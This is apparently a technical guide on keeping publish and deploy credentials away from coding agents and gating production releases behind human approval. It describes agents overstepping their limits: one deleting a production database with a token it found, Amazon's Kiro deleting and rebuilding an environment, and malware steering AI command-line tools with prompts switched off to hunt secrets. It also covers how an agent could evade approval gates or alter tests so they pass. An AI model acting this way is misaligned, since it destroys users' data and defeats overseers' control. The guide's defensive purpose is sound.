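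PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, and Cursor has its own. One rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so an agent could have followed that rule and still deleted the database.

### Amazon's Kiro: an agent with an engineer's role

The facts are less certain in a case at Amazon, because the press account relies on unnamed employees and the company disputes it. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a customer-facing system in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions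 as the engineer using it, and the change didn't need the approval from a second person that AWS normally requires.

Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and denies that AI was the cause. It says the event affected one AWS cost-tracking service in one region, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Stack quotes a further statement that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times also described a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon calls the claim that the second event affected AWS "entirely false".

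Both sides agree that an engineer had a role with too much authority and that an agent used it. Amazon argues that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That is true, and it is a good reason to narrow the role regardless of who or what uses it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources.

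By default, Kiro requests authorization before it acts, and users can configure which actions it may take. That check depends on the tool and its operator, but a limit on the role's permissions would have applied however the engineer had configured Kiro.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to production and trained its staff. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

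A later incident shows the limits of restricting an agent. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March. Amazon says only one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that case followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Because the engineer acted on the advice, removing the agent's credentials would not have prevented that outage. Internal documents obtained by CNBC mention plans for "controlled friction" in changes to critical parts of the site, but Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

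### Nx: a well-behaved agent does not protect a token

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. Juri Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that the token was a pipeline secret and wasn't taken from anyone's laptop. A pull_request_target workflow had pasted a pull request's title into a shell script, a flaw also used in several later attacks. The attackers used that workflow's repository token to run an altered version of the publish workflow, which gave them the npm token.

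An install script in the packages collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens from the machines that installed them, and uploaded them to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. According to SecurityWeek, the script often ran on developers' machines and sometimes in pipelines. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts switched off and instructed it to list files that might hold secrets.

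This part of the attack worked poorly. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini by default reads only the project's folder. Other attempts failed because of faulty settings or a lack of account credit.

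The refusals protected very few credentials. In Wiz's sample, the roughly 20,000 files the attackers obtained with AI tools contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. The attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000, mostly through ordinary code that found them without using a model. If a maintainer had an npm token in its usual file, the script could take it whether or not Claude refused. Wiz later found that almost 100 of the leaked npm tokens, over 40%, still worked.

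A second attack on Nx, in May 2026, began on a developer's machine and involved no AI tool. Jack Hsu (2026) recounts in Nx's *Postmortem* that, on the day of the TanStack attack, a contributor installed an outside project's dependencies, including a malicious TanStack package published 77 minutes earlier. The project's settings required a seven-day wait on new releases, but its older version of the package manager pnpm silently ignored the setting. The malware took the token saved by GitHub's command-line program and used it within 74 seconds.

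A week later, somebody published a malicious version of Nx Console, the company's editor extension, under the contributor's name. Any core contributor could then release the extension without anyone else's approval. Nx already required a second person to approve releases of its main packages, but had forgotten to require this for the extension.

Hsu writes that the malware could have obtained the token by reading the file, using GitHub's program to print the token, or searching that program's memory. Nx does not know which method the malware used. A coding agent with a shell could do the first two with ordinary commands.

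Agents also add to the number of installs that could bring in such malware. Bloom Security estimates 70 such installs a month on a typical machine and up to 350 on a developer's. Adebayo reports that a single agent installs between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day and that a typical machine runs three agents, which is consistent with the first estimate. The estimate of 350 is harder to reconcile with the article's figure of two to three direct installs a day on developers' machines, which makes 60 to 90 a month unless it refers to each agent. The counts leave out the further packages that each install brings with it.

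### Why the credential should not be in the session

A written rule can make a model less likely to attempt a forbidden action, but the server will still accept that action if the agent's credentials permit it. Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". Rules are still worth having because they probably prevent many mistakes. But if a rule failed in only one session in 10,000, a company with 50 developers who each run ten sessions a day would have about a dozen failures a year, and a single one may be enough to delete the production database. Nobody has published the real failure rate, and it can't be estimated from the four incidents because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

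It is also hard to know which credentials a session can use. Trent (2026), in *Secrets Are the Real Payload*, describes the usual places on a developer's machine:

- environment variables, which every program started from the same shell inherits
- files in the home directory that hold cloud keys, SSH keys and npm or PyPI logins
- settings files for AI tools, which often contain tokens for the services they connect to
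- the browser's saved sessions, which may let someone in without a second factor

Many agents read a project's `.env` file, a common place for passwords, to learn how the project works, so they can find a credential without bypassing any protection. A token also doesn't record why someone created it. Crane thought of his as a token for domain names, but it was valid for the whole account in Railway's API.

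Open-ended work makes this worse because nobody can decide beforehand what the agent will read. An agent fixing a bug may read issue comments, error messages, web pages and the documentation of a package it just installed, and a stranger could have planted instructions in any of them. The team can't check in advance what a general session will do while a credential is available, as it can for the publish job in the example repository, which runs a few fixed commands on a finished package.

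A better model may make fewer mistakes, and Amazon said it had no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools than without them. This weakens the case for keeping agents away from code, but it does little to justify giving them publish and deploy credentials, which they don't need to write code. The pipeline can release the finished work with its own credentials.

The developer in the example can most reliably keep the npm login and the production cloud profile from the agent by deleting them from the laptop. If the developer needs them for other work, the agent can run on a separate machine or in a container that can access only the project's folder. The container does not protect a token left in that folder, so the developer should search the folder for credentials first. Railway has not said exactly where on the machine PocketOS's token was.

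Another option is a secret manager, which supplies a credential to one command without leaving it in a file. Nx had recommended this setup for GitHub's command-line program before the attack, but the contributor's machine didn't use it. Nx now requires it. A secret manager makes theft harder, but an agent can still run the command that receives the credential. The malware in the Nx Console release also copied the contents of the secret manager 1Password if its command-line session was open. A publish credential is safer if the secret manager requires a fingerprint or password for each use, and safer still if the credential isn't on the machine.

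### Access to production for debugging

Some faults appear only in production. Suppose customers of the example web service can't pay for certain orders, but the same steps work on staging. An agent without access to the live logs and records would have to guess at the cause, and its developer would have to copy error messages into the session by hand. After losing a database, SaaStr wanted agents to have production access only with explicit, temporary authorization and a full record of their actions, rather than be permanently banned from it.

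Most debugging consists of reading. Replit gives its agent a read replica, a copy of the production database that follows the original and accepts no changes. The newest records may take a moment to appear, which seldom matters when someone is investigating an old order. A team that runs its own database can get a similar result with a temporary login. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator could create one like this:

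```sql
CREATE VIEW failed_orders AS
  SELECT id, status, error_code, created_at
  FROM orders WHERE status = 'failed';

CREATE ROLE debug_agent LOGIN PASSWORD '<random value>'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-01 15:00+00';

GRANT SELECT ON failed_orders TO debug_agent;
```

The first command creates a view of selected columns that leaves out names, addresses and payment details. The second creates a login whose password stops working at three o'clock. The third allows the login to read the view. PostgreSQL will reject an attempt to delete an order, whatever the agent has read or concluded. PostgreSQL does not close connections that are still open at three o'clock, so the administrator should end them and then remove the login.

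Read-only access also carries risks. An agent can leak anything it can read, as the GitLost demonstration showed with a private file. Live records may include text written by strangers, such as a delivery note, which could contain planted instructions. A read-only cloud role can also lead to write access if it lets the agent see a service's environment variables, which may include the production database password. Railway lets administrators restrict an environment to hide its variables from other members, but this also hides the logs that a debugging agent would need.

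A time limit on Crane's token might have helped PocketOS, since the token would probably have expired before the agent found it. But an agent with a fresh token can delete a database in nine seconds, so an hour-long limit does not make write access safe.

A broker can issue these temporary credentials without sharing the powerful one. The developer requests access to a system, and the broker checks the request, issues a login with limited access and records its use. Railway's MCP server, which connects agents to the platform, is a simple version of this. The developer logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the server issues short-lived tokens that are not stored on disk.

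An agent could misuse one of this server's tools on a project the developer selected, so Abdelwahab is too confident in saying that the fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". If an old account token were still on the disk, the agent could also bypass the server and call the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did. Setting up a broker makes sense only if the team also revokes the credentials it replaces.

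As with npm releases, the developer should approve each access request on a separate device. Otherwise an agent with a shell might approve its own request.

| What the agent needs | How the team can provide it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error logs | A temporary login that can only read logs | The logs may contain private data or planted instructions |
| Live records | A read-only copy or view without private columns | The agent may leak what it reads |
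| A test of a possible fix | A temporary copy of production, with private data removed | The fault may depend on the data that was removed |
| A correction to live data | A script that the agent writes and a separate job runs after approval | The reviewer may miss an error |

The last row covers cases where read access isn't enough, for example when a bug has already stored the wrong price on 300 orders. The agent can write the correction and test it on the copy, and the team can run it through the pipeline like any other change to production. In an emergency, a team that can't wait for the pipeline could grant write access to the affected table alone, after making a backup that the agent's login can't delete. An agent that misread its task could then damage the orders, but the team could restore them.

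## How a person approves the move from staging to production

A coding agent can fix a bug and test the fix without access to production. In the example repository, the agent's fix goes through release.yml like any other change, and the workflow pauses before production until a person approves. The GitHub environment called production enforces this pause. A job that names this environment can't start until it meets the environment's rules. Until then, it can't read the environment's secrets or request an OIDC token that identifies it as a production job.

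### The rules an environment can have

GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes the protections below. Public repositories can use all of them on any current plan, but private repositories need a paid plan.

| Protection | What it does | Plan needed for a private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Required reviewers | Holds the job until one of up to six listed people or teams approves it | Enterprise |
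| Wait timer | Delays the job by between one minute and 30 days | Enterprise |
| Branch and tag limits | Accepts jobs only from the branches or tags the team names | Pro, Team or Enterprise |
| Custom rules (preview) | Ask an outside system, through a GitHub App, whether the job may proceed | Enterprise |
| Environment secrets | Go only to jobs that name the environment and meet its rules | Pro, Team or Enterprise |

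In May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that environments were available for private repositories on every plan, but its current documentation still doesn't list the Free plan. Either way, a company on the Team plan can create a production environment for a private repository but can't require anyone to approve the jobs that use it.

Only one reviewer has to approve the job, even if the team lists six. A reviewer needs only read access to the repository, so the team can appoint someone who can't push code or change the settings. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the reviewer opens the waiting run from a notification, selects the environment, optionally adds a comment, and approves or rejects the job. After approval, the job starts as soon as it has met the other rules. If the reviewer rejects the job, the workflow fails.

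A reviewer can start a deployment and approve it alone unless an administrator turns on an option introduced in GitHub's *Actions* (2023). The option stops whoever started the run from approving it, but doesn't check who wrote the code. Since release.yml starts on a merge, the person blocked from approving is whoever merged the change. The developer whose agent wrote the change can still approve its deployment if a colleague merged it.

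If an agent merges a pull request with its own account, the developer who gave the agent its task can approve the deployment without anyone else having looked at it. GitHub's option to prevent self-review doesn't stop this, although GitHub describes it as ensuring that more than one person reviews each deployment. The team can fix this by not letting the agent's account merge, so that one person has to merge and a different person has to approve. A project with a single maintainer can't use the option, because nobody would be left to approve.

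The wait timer delays a job but doesn't require approval, so the job goes ahead when the time runs out even if nobody has looked at it. The timer can give a new build an hour on staging before it reaches users. GitHub starts counting when the job is triggered, so if a reviewer approves after two hours, a one-hour timer adds no further delay.

The branch limit can be set to accept only protected branches, but if the repository has none, every branch can deploy. The example team is better off choosing "Selected branches and tags" and entering main.

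Custom rules let a team consult a service such as Datadog, which monitors running software, or ServiceNow, which many companies use to record planned changes. Such a service could stop a release while production is failing. A job must meet every rule, so the team can combine a custom rule with a human reviewer.

The environment protects only the copy of a secret stored in it. If the repository's secrets still include an old copy of the production key, earlier jobs can use it without waiting for approval. GitHub also warns that self-hosted runners don't isolate jobs in containers, even when the jobs use environments. If several jobs share a machine, code left by an earlier job might still be running when the approved job receives its secrets.

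### One build from merge to production

Suppose a colleague merges the agent's fix for the checkout page. The release then goes as follows:

1. The build job builds the web service once and records the file's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing a single byte produces a different digest.
2. The staging job checks the file against the digest and deploys it to staging.
3. A test job tries out the running service on staging. It has no cloud credential.
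4. The production job waits for approval.
5. After approval, the production job fetches the same file, checks it against the same digest and deploys it.
6. The team watches error rates and completed orders, and returns to the previous build if they get worse.

If the production job rebuilt the service from the same commit, it might pick up a newer dependency or an altered file from a cache. Users would then get a build that nobody had tested.

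These are the main parts of the workflow. The example service runs on AWS Lambda, which keeps each uploaded build as a numbered version. An alias called `live` points to the version that users get.

```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
permissions: {}
jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    outputs:
      digest: ${{ steps.fingerprint.outputs.digest }}
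    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: ./build.sh                 # produces shop-web.zip
      - id: fingerprint
        run: echo "digest=$(sha256sum shop-web.zip | cut -d ' ' -f 1)" >> "$GITHUB_OUTPUT"
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@v5
        with:
          name: shop-web
          path: shop-web.zip

  # The staging job has the same steps as production, with its own
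  # environment and role. The test-staging job runs after it.

  production:
    needs: [build, test-staging]
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: production             # waits here for approval
    permissions:
      id-token: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v5
        with:
          name: shop-web
      - env:
          DIGEST: ${{ needs.build.outputs.digest }}
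        run: echo "$DIGEST  shop-web.zip" | sha256sum --check
      - uses: aws-actions/configure-aws-credentials@e3dd6a429d7300a6a4c196c26e071d42e0343502
        with:
          role-to-assume: arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/shop-production
          aws-region: eu-west-1
      - run: |
          VERSION=$(aws lambda update-function-code \
            --function-name shop-production --zip-file fileb://shop-web.zip \
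            --publish --query Version --output text)
          aws lambda update-alias --function-name shop-production \
            --name live --function-version "$VERSION"
```

The production job reads the digest from a variable instead of having it pasted into the script. The build job runs code from hundreds of dependencies, and one of them could replace the digest with a command. If the script had the value pasted in, that command would run in the job that holds the production credential, much as a command in a pull request title ran at Nx.

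A matching digest shows only that production gets the file that staging tested. If hostile code got into the build job, as it did at TanStack, the malicious file's digest will match too. The check is also only a step in the workflow file, since none of the environment's built-in rules checks the artifact. GitHub's March roadmap mentions "richer approval and attestation gates" as a longer-term goal, but GitHub has set no date for them.

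When the team merges often, several runs may be waiting for approval at once. If a reviewer approves Wednesday's run and then Tuesday's, production goes back to the older build. The team should reject the older runs when it approves a newer one.

Rejecting a run doesn't remove the change from main. If a reviewer turns down Tuesday's release because of a faulty discount calculation, Wednesday's release will contain the same calculation unless somebody reverts it.

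### A cloud role for production only

The production role's trust policy on AWS already checks the environment but not the branch, so it relies on GitHub to turn away other branches. In February 2026, AWS (2026) announced that trust policies could also check other claims in GitHub's tokens. The team can now write the condition like this:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:acme/shop:environment:production",
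    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:ref": "refs/heads/main",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:repository_id": "456789"
  }
}
```

A token has to match every line, so if an administrator accidentally opened the production environment to all branches, AWS would still refuse a job from any branch but main. The last line blocks a repository that a stranger has created under acme's old name. AWS lists all of these keys in its documentation, although GitHub's guide to deploying on AWS still says that AWS doesn't support such claims.

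AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* explains that a trust policy for GitHub must check the subject, and that AWS rejects a policy whose subject is only a wildcard. However, AWS accepts `repo:acme/shop:*`, which matches every branch and environment in the repository. The setup form asks for an organization, a repository and a branch but not an environment, and it enters a wildcard if the team leaves the branch blank. The team therefore has to edit the policy afterward to specify the environment.

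AWS can't directly check which event started the run, so a pull_request_target workflow that names production could still match all four lines. Terrateam, which makes software for automating infrastructure changes, recommends having GitHub add claims like the event to the subject, where AWS can check them.

No claim in GitHub's token identifies the person who approved the job, so AWS can't distinguish a token issued after a careful review from one issued after an administrator skipped the review. AWS can check that a job comes from the production environment, but the team depends on GitHub's settings to ensure that a person approved it.

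Other hosting services have begun to make similar checks. *Trusted publishing for GitHub Actions* (Arderne, 2026) describes how Trigger.dev, a platform for background tasks, can accept deployments only from a chosen GitHub environment. Its production environment rejects runs started by a pull request. But Trigger.dev builds the code on its own servers, so a team that deploys a commit to staging and then to production may get two separate builds.

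### Returning to the previous build

On Lambda, the team can undo a release by pointing the `live` alias at the previous version, which takes seconds and needs no new build. If the rollback job used the production environment, it would have to wait for a reviewer while customers saw errors.

The team can instead create an environment called `production-rollback`, which accepts jobs from main but has no reviewer. Its cloud role can move the alias but can't upload code, so the job can only choose among builds that have already been through the production job. Someone who misused the job could restore an old version with a known security hole. For most services that is a smaller risk than a slow rollback, and the team can reduce it by deleting versions it would never want to restore.

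### What the approver should see

GitHub's approval steps involve little more than selecting an environment and clicking a button, so the team has to supply the information for the decision. A job can write a summary on the run's page before the production job starts to wait. For the checkout fix, it might look like this:

| Question | Summary for this release |
|---|---|
| What is live now? | Build `7c1e…`, released on Monday |
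| What would replace it? | Build `b94d…`, which passed its tests on staging |
| What has changed since Monday? | Three pull requests, with a link to all their changes together; one alters how the service calculates tax |
| Which tests ran? | 412 passed and two were skipped; the release changes one existing test |
| Does the database change? | It gains one empty column |
| Who or what wrote the code? | An agent wrote two of the pull requests and a developer wrote the third; each has a link to its review |
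| What is the way back? | Switch to Monday's build, which also works with the new column |

The comparison has to start from the live version, because the latest merge may be a small part of the release. Here the checkout fix triggered the reviewer's notification, but the release also changes the tax calculation. GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment* explains that GitHub keeps a record each time a job deploys to an environment. A script can therefore look up the commit of the last successful production deployment and list every change since.

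Test results need context when an agent wrote the code, because an agent that can't get a test to pass might change the test, and the total would still look fine. A list of the tests that the release changes or skips shows the reviewer where to check for this.

GitHub's record of which account opened a pull request is more reliable evidence of who wrote a change than Git's author field, where the person making a commit can enter any name. TanStack's attacker made up a "claude" identity this way. GitHub's record is better only if agents have their own accounts, because if an agent pushes under a developer's login, the summary will credit the developer.

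A fixed script should compile the summary from GitHub's records, in a job that doesn't run the new code. A model could add a readable description of the changes, but a stranger's text in the code or an issue might influence it. The description should therefore be labeled as model-written, and the facts in the table shouldn't depend on it.

### Changes that a rollback may not undo

Returning to the previous build changes the running code but not the database. Database changes usually come as migrations, scripts that alter the structure of the tables. Suppose a release renames the column `total` to `amount`. If the team then returns to the previous build, that build will still query `total`, and every order page will fail. If the migration deleted a column, returning to the previous build won't recover its data. The team could restore a backup, but would lose all orders placed since the backup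 was made.

Spreading the change over several releases is safer. The first adds `amount` and fills in both columns. The second reads from `amount` but keeps `total` up to date. The third stops using `total`, and a separate migration deletes the column only when the team is sure it won't need an older build. Until that last step, the team can go back one release. The approver knows which step is final and can ask for a fresh backup before it.

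Database migrations should have their own job and environment, for example `production-database`, with a login that can alter tables. The ordinary deploy job doesn't need that login. The approver should see the exact commands and how the migration went on a copy of production, including how long it took, because a change that takes a second on a small staging database might lock a large production table for an hour.

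Infrastructure changes alter the cloud resources that the service runs on, such as its database server or network rules. Many teams describe these resources in files for Terraform, a tool that compares the description with what exists, produces a plan listing what it would create, change or delete, and then applies the plan. The approver should read the plan, and the team should apply that saved plan instead of calculating a new one, just as production should get the same build that was tested in staging.

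An approver checks a Terraform plan for the word "replaced", which means that Terraform will delete a resource and create a new one. That hardly matters for a web server that stores nothing, but a new database starts out empty, and restoring the old description and applying it again would only create another empty database. Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt an environment at Amazon without a second person's approval. A plan would have given an approver a list of deletions to read. Cloud providers also offer deletion protection for databases, which guards against deletion if an approver misreads the plan.

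HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted version of Terraform, waits for a person to confirm each plan unless the team has chosen to apply plans automatically. It gets its AWS access through OIDC, and AWS can limit a role to one phase of the run, so a team can give the plan phase a read-only role and restrict the role that makes changes to the apply phase. Teams often run a plan for every pull request, including those from agents, and planning can run code from the proposed files. If the team uses a wildcard for the phase, that code could get the role that makes changes before anyone has approved the plan.

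### Ways around the approval

An agent that can edit workflow files could delete the line `environment: production`. The job would then start without approval, but it would also lose its access, because GitHub would withhold the environment's secrets and AWS would reject the token's subject. The agent wouldn't gain access by naming a new environment either. GitHub would create the environment without protection rules, but it would have no secrets and no cloud role would trust it.

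The more dangerous edit leaves that line alone and changes the steps below it. After someone merges it, the reviewer sees what looks like a normal release, and the approved job runs the new commands with the production credential. A rule on main that requires review from code owners stops such an edit from merging without their approval. The team lists the owners in a file called CODEOWNERS, which should assign both the workflow folder and itself to people who understand the pipeline. Terrateam recommends this, and *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action* (Houwing, 2026) includes reviewed workflows among the protections for repositories that publish actions.

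The team should also turn off the setting that lets GitHub Actions approve pull requests. Otherwise, an agent in a workflow could give an ordinary approval to another agent's change. Houwing notes that GitHub added this setting in 2022 but left approvals on by default to keep existing workflows working.

Third-party actions can change even if the workflow file doesn't, so the approved job also needs a lockfile. GitHub (2026) cautions that locking an action doesn't show that it is safe, so somebody has to review it before the team locks it.

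An agent could also approve a release through the reviewer's own account. GitHub's instructions for approving a deployment don't include a second factor, unlike npm's for approving a package, so an agent on the reviewer's laptop could use the open browser or GitHub's command-line program. The rule against self-review blocks this if the agent also started the run under the reviewer's account, but not if a colleague started it by merging the change. The agent should have its own account, which isn't on the list of required reviewers, and the reviewer should approve from a device that doesn't run an agent. Someone with read access who doesn't write code for the project is a good choice of reviewer, because they have less reason to run an agent on their device.

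Anyone with another credential that can update production can skip the approval. That credential might be a cloud key from before the team adopted OIDC, a developer's cloud profile or another role with a wildcard in its trust policy. The team should check every identity in the cloud account and remove the right to update the production service from all but the deploy and rollback roles. After revoking an old key, somebody should try to use it, because Cline revoked the wrong one by mistake. For roles that accept GitHub's tokens, AWS lets a company check the new claims in a resource control policy, which applies across many accounts. That policy could refuse tokens from outside the approved environments even if somebody later writes a careless trust policy.

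The fourth route is the emergency path, which by default lets an administrator send a release to production without a reviewer. The administrator opens the waiting run, clicks "Start all waiting jobs" and writes a comment. GitHub introduced this in March 2023 as a way to "break glass". An agent working under an administrator's login might be able to do the same. Unticking "Allow administrators to bypass configured protection rules" removes this option.

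The team then needs another way to release an urgent fix at night. It can add the people on call to the list of reviewers, any one of whom can approve a release. If the person on call also merged the fix, the rule against self-review will stop them from approving it, so the team needs a second reviewer it can wake. A team too small for that could leave the bypass on, restrict administrator rights to one account that no agent can use, and alert everyone when somebody uses the bypass. Many emergencies won't need any of this, since the rollback job can restore the previous build without a reviewer.

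GitHub may also be unavailable. It reported five incidents of degraded service in August 2026. To deploy during an outage, the team can keep an AWS role that a person can use only with a second factor, and only for up to an hour at a time. That person should work on a machine without an agent, because an agent there could use the open session. Afterwards the team has to record which build it deployed, or the next approver will see a comparison with the wrong version.

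Even with the bypass closed, administrators can reopen it, change the list of reviewers or delete the environment. Deleting the environment removes its rules and secrets, and the next run that names production creates it again with no rules. Because the new environment has the same name, AWS would accept its tokens. An agent should therefore never have an administrator's login, even for a task unrelated to deployment.

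### GitLab and n8n

GitLab's equivalent is the protected environment. GitLab's *Deployment approvals* and GitLab's *Protected environments* describe a stricter set of defaults than GitHub's.

| | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals needed | One | As many as the team's rules require, with one per person |
| Approving a run one started | Allowed unless the team prevents it | Prevented unless the team allows it |
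| After approval | The job starts once it has met the other rules | Somebody has to start the job by hand |
| Who can change the rules | Repository administrators | Maintainers, a role below owner |
| Who can override them | Repository administrators, unless the team prevents it | Administrators of the GitLab installation, who can approve any deployment |
| Plan for private projects | Enterprise for required reviewers | Premium or Ultimate |

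GitLab makes it easier to separate the people who write code from those who release it, because a team can give a group permission to deploy to production without letting its members push or merge code. A company can also protect all its production environments at once by setting rules for a group of projects. A developer who maintains one project, or an agent using that developer's account, can't override those rules.

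These group rules apply to a tier, such as production, and each project sets its environments' tiers in its pipeline file. Someone who can edit that file might be able to avoid the group's rule by relabelling production as a testing environment, so the project should also protect the environment by name. GitLab argued in *First-class concept for Deployment Approval (API Based)* against defining approval rights in the pipeline file, and setting the tier there partly reintroduces that problem.

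An approver's departure can also weaken a rule. If GitLab permanently deletes the account of a rule's only approver, any maintainer can approve releases from then on, including an agent that has the maintainer role.

Production jobs are harder to identify in AWS when they come from GitLab.com than when they come from GitHub. AWS can check whether a GitLab.com job's branch is protected, but the environment is missing from both AWS's list of GitLab.com claims and GitLab's default subject. As a result, GitLab's approval rule would hold back the deploy job, but a test job on the same branch might still get the production role.

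GitLab's *Deployment safety* also describes deploy freeze windows, periods in which a team wants no releases. These can stop a job, unlike the freeze that Lemkin typed to Replit's agent. But GitLab only sets a variable during the freeze, and the pipeline file has to check it, so the protection depends on who can edit that file.

n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, separates approval from deployment more clearly than either platform. According to n8n's *Environments*, someone first promotes a change from the development instance, which by default setup with Git means committing it to a branch for production. A team can require a review before the change gets there. Nothing happens in production until somebody on the production instance applies the change. Only owners and administrators can take any of these steps. The feature is still a preview for enterprise customers, and n8n recommends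 trying it on test instances first. Because the approved change waits in an ordinary Git branch, the team should protect that branch as well, or an agent with push access might add something between the review and the release.

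## Whether human approval catches bad changes

An approval step withholds the production credential until a person approves the release, so it can stop an unattended release even if that person reads very little. But to catch a faulty change, the reviewer has to look at it and recognise the fault.

| Problem | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| An intruder starts a release | Know that nobody planned one, and decline |
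| A planned release contains a wrong tax calculation | Read the change to the tax code |
| A planned release contains files from a poisoned cache | Compare the finished build with the previous one, because the source code looks normal |

Research on approval mostly measures whether people spot faults. The results are discouraging, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

### DORA's survey of formal approval

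DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group at Google, surveyed almost 1,000 software professionals for its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019). It sorted their teams into four groups by how often they released, how long a change took to reach production, how fast they recovered from failures and what share of their changes caused a failure. Respondents whose organization required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its explanation, which the survey data supported, is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which fail more often.

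The survey can't show that approval boards caused the poor results. DORA questioned people once, recruited them through mailing lists and social media, and analysed correlations between their answers. Bad outages may lead companies to add approvals, as Amazon did after the Kiro incident. Part of the 2.6 figure follows from how DORA defined performance, since a board slows releases and slow releases count towards placing a team in the lowest group. The finding on failed changes doesn't have that flaw, but a survey of this size could miss a modest benefit.

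DORA agrees that nobody should control a change from start to finish. *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review the change during development, backed by automated tests and monitoring. An approver on the same team, like the one in the example repository, is closer to that colleague than to an approval board. The survey covered service failures, not attacks, so it doesn't show how well an approval stops a stolen credential.

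Other evidence on boards is mixed. *Implementing Technology Change*, a review of financial firms by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed and that some rejected none in 2019, according to the software vendor Kosli. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlates strongly with service availability, but a company may well call its process effective because its services stay up.

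### What DORA found about AI-written code

DORA's 2025 survey drew nearly 5,000 responses. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes AI as an amplifier of what a team already does well or badly. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI led teams to deliver more software, but often reduced stability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gain was "not a huge improvement". The survey may also have come too early to capture much about agents. In *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), Riggins recalls that 61% of the developers surveyed had never interacted with an agent.

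DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI uses the term "verification tax", which Kodus' *DORA 2026* explains as the extra effort of checking whether AI-written code is reliable, secure and suited to the rest of the system. This puts more pressure on tests and approvals. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report warns that adopting AI worsens existing disorder in organizations without strong reviews and mature platforms. None of this measures how many bad changes a reviewer catches. Google has also decided to stop running DORA's annual survey.

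### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

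The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers whose load had doubled were probably reading each change less closely. Still, a silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a good change may need no comment.

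Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The lower share of reverts could mean that human review had been preventing few of the faults that lead to a revert, or that the AI reviewers were catching them instead. The study can't separate these explanations.

Reverts are also a coarse measure, because developers often fix a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. Counting reverts also misses outages, code that becomes harder to maintain, and backdoors nobody has noticed.

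CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that AI-driven changes break more often and take longer to fix. CircleCI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a pipeline service, but the findings can both be true if teams fix broken changes without reverting them.

### What a 97% acceptance rate means

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than release pipelines do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the agent's requests for permission to do things such as run a command. The likely cause, which Anthropic had described earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

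The 97% acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, of which five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would accept 99.5% of them, and someone who never read a prompt would accept 100%, so the acceptance rate hardly distinguishes the two. The same problem applies to the approval boards, because people who expect a review may withdraw their worst proposals beforehand.

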